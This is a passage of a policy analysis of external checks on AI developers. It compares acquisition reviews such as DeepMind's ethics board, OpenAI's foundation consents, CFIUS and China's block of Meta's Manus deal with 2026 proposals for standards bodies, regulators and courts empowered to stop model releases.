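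OpenAI attributed these measures to its own assessment and didn't mention the government's review in that account. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials asked for more protection, found nothing to add or lacked the time to look closely. Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He noted that it was voluntary but said "we of course did it."

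## Refusing an acquisition

An acquisition can weaken a developer's safety arrangements even if nobody releases a new model. The buyer gets control of the models and their safeguards, and it can replace the people who promised to use them carefully.

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, later set up a health division whose app, Streams, used hospital patients' data. DeepMind repeatedly promised never to share that data with Google. In November 2018 it announced that Google would take control of Streams. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* concluded that the promise seemed to be weakening. Google may have handled the data well, but patients had been told it would never have the data.

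In some ways, an acquisition is easier to review than a release, because it happens once, on a planned closing date, and there is a contract to read. But a reviewer cannot test how a buyer will behave in three years the way it can test a model before release. Even the buyer may not know, because its managers and finances will change. The information gap between the reviewer and the companies may therefore be smaller than for a release, but only because neither can reliably predict the buyer's behavior.

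### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind negotiated with Google from a strong position. It had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by making games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, and Facebook was also interested. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to make sure nobody abused the technology. The companies hadn't announced this, and Efrati learned of it from two people familiar with the deal.

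Hodson later described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform intellectual tasks at least as well as people. One anonymous source said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of this technology after the sale.

If the source was right, the board had a significant power, but it would matter only once DeepMind had built AGI, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. Nothing in Hodson's account suggests that the board could stop an ordinary product or the sale itself. Another source said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. The board might have protected DeepMind's managers from Google, but it wasn't independent of them.

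Outsiders could not check whether the board did anything. Three years after the sale, DeepMind would not say who was on the board or whether it had met, according to the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised*. The members' names were still secret when Hodson wrote in 2019, and there is no public record of the board stopping anything.

DeepMind's founders kept seeking more independence from Google. They considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff that the talks with Google had ended. He said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*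 (2021).

By then DeepMind had much less bargaining power. Its staff were loyal to Hassabis and its successes made Google look good, but it had lost £282 million in 2017 and needed Google's money. The best time to demand a stronger board was before the sale. An outside reviewer could have refused the sale until the companies published the agreement and named the board's members. Hassabis might have welcomed this, since he also wanted to limit Google's control.

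### Sales and purchases by OpenAI

OpenAI's rules for a sale are much more specific, and they are public in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the agreements that allowed the company to restructure. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation must approve in writing before OpenAI Group, the company it controls, agrees to sell material assets. It must also approve any "Deemed Liquidation Event", which generally means a merger or sale that transfers control. The foundation keeps these rights for as long as it holds its special Class N shares, and only its board can decide to give those up.

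The attorneys general have a weaker right, which is to receive 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control. In California, the notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general can request more information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't use up the 21 days by holding back documents.

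However, the agreement doesn't let the attorney general veto a sale. Officials who objected would have to persuade the foundation or use their existing powers over charities, probably in court. Three weeks is a short time to prepare a case about a company so large that the foundation's stake alone is worth nearly $200 billion.

| Deal | Does the foundation have to consent? | Do the attorneys general get 21 days' notice? |
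|---|---|---|
| Another company takes control of OpenAI Group | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Group sells material assets but keeps its independence | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Group sells a minor asset | No | No |
| OpenAI Group buys a company with cash or Class B shares | No | No |
| OpenAI Group buys a company with a new kind of share that can vote on directors | Yes, to the new shares | Only if the deal weakens the foundation's rights |

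These rights mostly cover what OpenAI sells. They don't require the foundation's consent when OpenAI buys a smaller developer with stricter safety rules, or a company that tests OpenAI's models, unless the way OpenAI pays or restructures triggers another consent right. The agreement exempts Class B shares issued for an acquisition.

The Safety and Security Committee partly fills this gap, because it could halt releases by a developer that OpenAI had bought. Whether it has a say in the purchase itself depends on its unpublished contract with OpenAI. Halting releases would not help if OpenAI bought one of its evaluators, because the harm would be the evaluator's loss of independence.

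The foundation's consent may also be less of an obstacle than it looks, because its board overlaps almost completely with the company's. Most of the people voting on a merger would already have voted on it as company directors, perhaps after months of negotiating the deal.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI had acted without the foundation's consent when it was required, and knew of no action that would have triggered the 21 days' notice. The company's planned stock market listing might require the foundation's consent. If so, the campaign wants the foundation to publish its written approval.

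### Foreign buyers

Governments can already refuse some acquisitions, mainly when the buyer is foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security. Its members answer to the government, so the companies can't remove them.

The buyer and seller can file a short declaration or a full notice, and they can show a draft to the committee's staff first. CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice once it accepts it, and another 45 to investigate if it finds a concern. In extraordinary circumstances, it can extend the investigation once, by 15 days. If CFIUS can't resolve its concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. A single round takes about four months at most.

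The committee can also approve a deal with conditions, and it assigns an agency to check that the companies comply. Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. That figure excludes deals that companies abandoned when they expected a refusal.

According to a longer report from the research service, *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the president can block a deal if there is "credible evidence" of a threat and no other law would address it. The standard is fairly low, but a higher one would be hard to meet when the threat is something the buyer might do years later.

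The law generally stops the committee from publishing the commercial secrets that companies give it. The government, in turn, typically used to tell a foreign buyer nothing about its evidence, according to *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis on the case that changed this.

In 2012 President Obama, citing national security, ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell several wind farm projects it had bought in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2014 that the order had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the decision and give it a chance to respond, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). Courts can examine how the president reached such a decision but not whether it was right, as the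 law firm Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains.

A reviewer of AI deals should follow the same rule, because a company that sees the evidence can correct mistakes in it. When officials suspended Fable 5, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Even under *Ralls*, though, the government can withhold classified material, which may be the most important evidence. Ralls also had to sue, and won almost two years after the president's order.

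CFIUS can't review one American developer's purchase of another if no foreign investor is involved. Competition authorities may examine such a deal, but mainly to see whether it would reduce competition, and a buyer could pass that test while planning to dismantle the other company's safety team.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

In 2026 China made Meta give up Manus, an AI company Meta had already bought. Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Its founders started the business in Beijing in 2022, then moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off most of the Beijing staff. Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

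Several Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January. In March the authorities restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement cited laws and regulations but gave no reasons and didn't name Meta, according to Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026). Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

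Journalists have since reported some likely grounds. According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, officials objected to the transfer of advanced technology to a foreign buyer. They claimed authority over a Singapore company because engineers in China had built its product. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) cites national security. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that China also wanted leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. These grounds have little to do with whether Meta would operate Manus's agents safely.

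The same person thought the order was mostly a warning, because a completed deal is hard to undo. But in August Manus said it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare reversal for such a prominent deal. Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase, and gave them until 23 August to save copies.

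Meta had already built some of Manus's technology into its own products by the time of the order. After a buyer returns a company to its former owners, the buyer's engineers still know what they learned from it. An acquisition should therefore wait until the reviewer has decided, as long as the reviewer has a deadline. If China had made Meta wait, it could have stopped the deal without this disruption.

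### How the case compares with releases

A power to refuse is easier to justify for the sale of a leading developer than for a single release, because a new owner could abolish the body that reviews all later releases. The earlier numbers give a rough estimate of the loss. If a dangerous model does 40 times as much harm as a safe one does good, each release is worth 0.455 with a strong reviewer and −1.05 without review. Losing the reviewer would therefore reduce the value of each release by about 1.5, or about 15 in total over the next ten releases.

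If there is a one in five chance that the buyer would abolish the reviewer and release everything, the expected loss is 3, so the sale is worth approving only if it does at least as much good as three safe releases. If a dangerous model does only 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the expected loss falls to 1.4.

Delay also usually does less harm to an acquisition than to a model release. Delaying a model keeps a useful tool from its customers, while both companies in a merger can normally keep operating as they wait. But a developer that is running out of money might need a faster decision.

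The weakness in the case for refusing an acquisition is the reviewer's evidence. The buyer's record and the terms of the deal are a poor guide to how the buyer will handle a model that doesn't exist yet. Refusing every sale would be a mistake, because some would make AI safer. A struggling developer might cut its safety staff if it couldn't sell itself to a more careful rival. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start helping it, which could conceivably lead to a merger.

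Approving an acquisition with conditions is often better than refusing it. A buyer could agree to keep the existing release reviewer for ten years, with the same budget and access to information, and to let it sue if the buyer broke the agreement. The body reviewing the sale would then need to predict much less about the buyer's conduct. The terms would have to be public, unlike those for DeepMind's ethics board, so that outsiders could tell whether the buyer was keeping to them. If a buyer refused such terms, that would be a good reason to reject the sale.

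The case for giving a review body the power to refuse is weaker for most of a developer's acquisitions than for its releases. Many acquisitions have little to do with dangerous abilities, and the developer's existing reviewers can still examine any model that results. Advance notice would usually be enough. However, the review body should be able to refuse the purchase of an external evaluator, because an evaluator can't be independent of a developer that owns it.

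## Proposals of 2026 for who should hold the power to refuse

The main proposals of 2026 for outside checks on AI developers concern releases rather than acquisitions. Most call for tests or audits, but only some let anyone stop a release. They differ on who decides, what evidence the decider sees, what happens if nobody decides, how strong the evidence of danger must be before someone can refuse a release, and how a developer can appeal.

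### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which later announcements list under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The commitments are voluntary, though CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called them "morally binding".

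Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the one-page text, which sets out four layers of controls. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

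The text gives no one the power to stop a release. A determined committee might treat its duty to get problems fixed as a reason to delay a launch, but the rest of the board would have to give it that authority. The auditors assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", which could be true even if the model is too dangerous to release.

The accord therefore leaves nearly everything to the company. It doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Releases go ahead by default, and the accord gives nobody the power to refuse one, so it has no standard of proof or appeal process. It adds little at OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, but it could matter more at a company whose directors have never had to read an outside safety report.

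The text had no deadlines, so on 3 December the companies and administration officials agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline and still release several models before an auditor reported on any of them.

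It is also unclear who would respond if a company ignored the accord. In October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, but nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcement, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks. Its charter reportedly has it consider whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a law would narrow the information gap but would not give anyone the power to reject releases or acquisitions.

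### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, now the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a stronger plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. It proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Thomas (2026) had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had included a version in its own policy framework in June.

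The body would first choose benchmarks to decide which models are advanced enough to need review. Developers would volunteer those models for up to 30 days of testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, among other dangers. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which would give the body the power to reject releases. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

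Hassabis told Axios that most of the board's members would be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). That would help, but he doesn't explain in his essay who would appoint or remove them, how likely a danger must be for a model to fail, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision. One option is an appeals process like FINRA's, in which a broker can appeal a disciplinary decision to the SEC and then to a federal court.

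The default rule needs more detail too. A model that must pass a test presumably can't be released until it passes. But developers might press for automatic approval after 30 days, which would give the body the same weakness the FDA had before 1962, when a company could sell a new drug if the agency didn't object in time.

At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with the developers. A developer that helps design a test can steer it away from its model's weak points, so a pass would be weaker evidence than it appears. Hassabis recognises this danger and wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from developers.

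In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, focus on what the review body could see. They point out that developers currently grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under confidentiality agreements. They propose that each developer commit funding and model access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

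They also want the body to certify a company's testing and monitoring rather than one version of a model, because models change quickly. This would handle minor updates much better than a 30-day review of each one. But a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model, so a body with the power to reject would also have to examine major new models individually.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

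Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a weaker version. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight around the end of the year. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies originally wanted federal supervision. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, Li's (李) Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

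The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also clarify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself, and nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

FINRA's power comes from US law, which generally requires firms that trade for the public to join it, so a firm that it expels loses its business. The new authority would copy FINRA without the government's backing, so a developer that left it could carry on as before.

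The authority may also struggle to appear independent. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, although the working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject extremely well, but Christiano would be advising on rules for a company that his foundation controls.

### Whether a standards body would have saved Fable 5

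Hassabis called the government's treatment of Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". His standards body might have shortened the suspension of Fable 5 but probably wouldn't have prevented it. Officials had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon still reported a flaw two days afterward. A longer review might have caught that flaw first, but it couldn't have found every possible flaw.

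The body would have been more useful after Amazon raised the alarm, because Hassabis wants developers to work with it on serious problems that emerge after release. Its staff could have checked whether weaker models could do the same things, which was the main point in dispute. Both sides would then have had an assessment from someone other than Anthropic or the officials threatening the company.

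But the Commerce Department would still have had its export controls, since creating a standards body doesn't repeal them. The officials' suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos would also have remained if they hadn't shared it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a small group with security clearances that would use intelligence to improve the tests. A similar group could have told the body in confidence what worried officials. To prevent a repeat, Congress would probably also have to limit officials to a short emergency pause while the body investigated.

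### An agency with the power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to hold the power to refuse. In an essay published on 10 June, he argues that the risks now justify "more serious and binding regulation", and that the best model is an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Advanced AI models would have to go through technical testing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026), he also proposed mandatory outside audits and wanted governments to be able to shut down a system with unacceptable risks. Two days after the essay was published, the government shut down two Anthropic models without any such agency, testing or audit process.

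Unlike a private body, an agency could require developers to hand over evidence, and developers couldn't resign from it. But creating an agency wouldn't by itself ensure that reviewers know as much about the models as developers do. The FAA relies heavily on manufacturers' own engineers to check their designs, an arrangement that drew severe criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate, because developers employ so many of the people who understand the models.

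Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would divide the power by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release. American competition authorities work in a similar way when they ask a court to block a merger. This process would give a developer more than the phone call and 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June. The developer would see at least some of the government's evidence, a judge with no stake in the dispute would hear both sides, and the loser could normally appeal to a higher court.

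What a judge could block would depend on what the department had to prove. Suppose it had to meet the usual standard in American civil cases and show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous. In the earlier example, a model that fails the strong test has only a 29.6% chance of being dangerous, so the judge would have to allow the release of every model that failed.

A second independent test would help the department, because failing both tests raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 77%. But more than a third of dangerous models would pass at least one test and go on sale. If a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good, and the good done by one safe model counts as 1, the average net benefit per model is 0.58 when the department stops only models that fail both tests and 0.73 when it stops those that fail either. If the harm is 40 times as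 large, the figures are 0.22 and 0.69, so the stricter standard of proof loses most of the value of the evidence.

Much of this problem would disappear if the department had to show that a release more likely than not poses an unreasonable *risk*. A 30% chance of a catastrophe is an unreasonable risk even though the catastrophe probably won't happen. A court could then keep its ordinary standard of proof without requiring near-certainty about the model.

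Speed is a harder problem, because a judge can issue a temporary order quickly but still needs someone to explain the technical evidence, some of which may be secret. A law could let the department pause a release for a few days and then require it to go to court or lift the pause. The department could then act quickly in a real emergency, and the Fable 5 suspension would have ended much sooner unless officials could defend it.

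### Assessors with a licence

Other proposals give private assessors a larger role. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that defines a safety framework, would have government-licensed assessors check developers. It includes many of the accord's principles, such as strong internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Unlike the accord, it would be law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill circulated in June, also has a part on independent verification.

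Licensing lets a government influence assessors without hiring hundreds of testers. An assessor that approved models carelessly could lose its licence and with it all its business. But a licence to assess models doesn't include the power to reject them. If the developer still decides on the release, the assessor can only advise, though ignoring its warning could be very awkward for the developer in a later lawsuit.

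California has taken similar steps. In October it enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In November the panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom suggested, among its recommendations, that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which licensing alone doesn't do. Newsom also promoted an AI "kill switch" to halt dangerous releases, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

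A Californian power to halt releases could have national effects, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. This makes it attractive while Congress does nothing. It would work less well if many states adopted the same power, because the most pessimistic state could then block a release for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues warned of this problem in groups where every member has a veto. A state could avoid it by accepting another state's review.

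OpenAI's own federal blueprint relies on a different kind of pressure, a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists the gate among the blueprint's most important requirements, along with evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. The gate would presumably stop government agencies from buying a model that hadn't met the requirements. Losing government customers would hurt the developer, but everyone else could still use the model.

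### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has more power than most of these proposals would create. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and seek access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where it considers this necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

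The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so they go on sale by default. This works reasonably well for a model that the developer can switch off, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little authority over internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

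In November, Australia announced a plan for a new regulator that would enforce similar duties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules. The announced duties don't include getting approval before a release.

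The table compares five of the schemes. It shows Hassabis's standards body in its later, mandatory stage.

| Scheme | Who decides | What they see | Default | Standard of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer, with a board committee overseeing fixes | Reports from internal teams and the auditor | Release goes ahead | None, as nobody can refuse | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under federal supervision | The model, for up to 30 days | Release waits for a pass | The body's tests, with no stated cutoff | Not specified |
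| Planned Standards Authority | Not settled | Not settled, as it may not run tests | Release goes ahead | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | What the department and the developer present | Release goes ahead unless the judge stops it | The department must persuade the judge | A higher court |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, and the model if it asks | Release goes ahead | The restriction must be necessary and appropriate | The EU's courts |

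### Political misuse and capture

A government that can block dangerous models can also block models from a company it dislikes. The suspension of Fable 5 came during the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. The staffing of CAISI, the federal testing centre, is also a concern. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months.

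Defenders of a standards body reply that it would limit politicians' influence. This was part of its appeal even to David Sacks, who generally opposes licensing. The protection might be weak, because the president appoints the members of the SEC, which would probably supervise the body. Anthropic's proposal to make officials convince a judge offers better protection, but officials who must prepare for court will sometimes let a doubtful model through.

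Moving the power away from politicians brings it closer to the companies. Kahn collects several complaints about FINRA. A former head of enforcement there argued that its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. In its first year with the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in disputes with brokers, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none.

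FINRA already requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, so the independent majority Hassabis proposes would not be enough by itself. Nguyen and colleagues worry that public members may gradually develop their own conflicts of interest. They propose instead that the industry pay for shared testing equipment and that only neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe.

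Large developers could also use a reviewer against their competitors by supporting rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Li reports fears that the planned authority would shut out makers of open models, who may have little say in its standards. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. A small company that reached the frontier would still need help paying for review.

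The accord also creates a legal risk because the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing companies of coordinating to slow AI development. A federally supervised body would probably be easier to defend than a private arrangement among three rivals.

### Delay and a reviewer that can't finish

Developers object that a month is a long time in AI. The administration evidently agreed to some extent. It asked for 90 days of access before release in an earlier draft of Trump's June order and about 30 in the final version, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

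If a model is useful for a year before a better one replaces it, a 30-day delay for review loses roughly 8% of its benefit. In the example where a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good, that delay would reduce the value of a strong review from 0.655 to about 0.585 per model, and a 90-day delay would reduce it to about 0.44. Both are much better than the −0.05 from releasing everything without review. For a model that couldn't do much harm, even a 30-day delay wouldn't be worthwhile.

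These figures depend on the reviewer finishing on time. According to Li, some people planning the new authority doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Reviewing a single argument in DeepMind's safety case took roughly four months of full-time work, and the reviewers didn't test the model. At that rate, a body would need about 16 skilled people per model to check four such arguments within 30 days, and nearly 50 if three developers submitted models in the same month.

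That is a small team for a government agency, and the leading developers could easily pay for it. Finding the people would be harder. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and rules to stop evaluators from using the job as a route to working for a developer. Those measures would take years to produce many experts. In the meantime, a reviewer could start work while a model is still being trained, as *Certified Safe* proposed, and use the last 30 days only to check what had changed.

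### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis would apply his tests to the most advanced models from any country, open or closed, before they could enter the US market. This would give foreign companies that want American customers a reason to cooperate. But an American reviewer couldn't stop people in the US from downloading a Chinese model's weights from a foreign website. The rule would be easier to enforce against businesses that host or sell the model.

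The problem is already practical. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best American models. Hassabis himself told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and even more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. Kahn adds that a country could build a model for its own army and never sell it in the United States.

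Critics can reasonably argue that a strict American review would hold back careful companies while others caught up. The reply is that the review would cover the strongest models first, and the months before others match them would give companies and hospitals time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. This argument weakens as the gap between American and foreign models narrows, and it would fail if reviews took longer than the gap.

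### Those who want no gate, and those who want a real one

Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the draft order for a public-private regulator but signed the accord. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each company's technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Sacks went further and treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On this view, companies should be responsible for their own products, with auditors to check them.

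Leaving the power to refuse with the developer has some merit. A company's engineers know its models best and can act within minutes, and a company with a reputation to protect has good reasons to be careful. But because the harm falls on other people, releasing a model that has failed the developer's own tests can be profitable. An auditor who can only write a report may not change the developer's mind.

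Amodei also signed the accord but called it only "a start". Others doubt that voluntary arrangements are worth much. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable". Representative Lori Trahan complained that Trump's task force had no backing from Congress. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the companies' offer of common standards, provided the standards are enforceable and governments and civil society help write them.

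Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety organisation, takes a position between the two camps. In criticism that Kahn quotes, he accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but called for independent audits and a clear plan for making the tests mandatory. The tests need a trial period, because a body that rejected models on the basis of bad tests would soon lose its authority. But Hassabis's plan has no date for making them mandatory and doesn't specify who would decide that they are good enough. If the developers had a say in that decision, they could keep the review voluntary for as long as they liked. Congress could instead set a date on which passing becomes compulsory, and let the body postpone it only by publishing evidence that its tests aren't ready.
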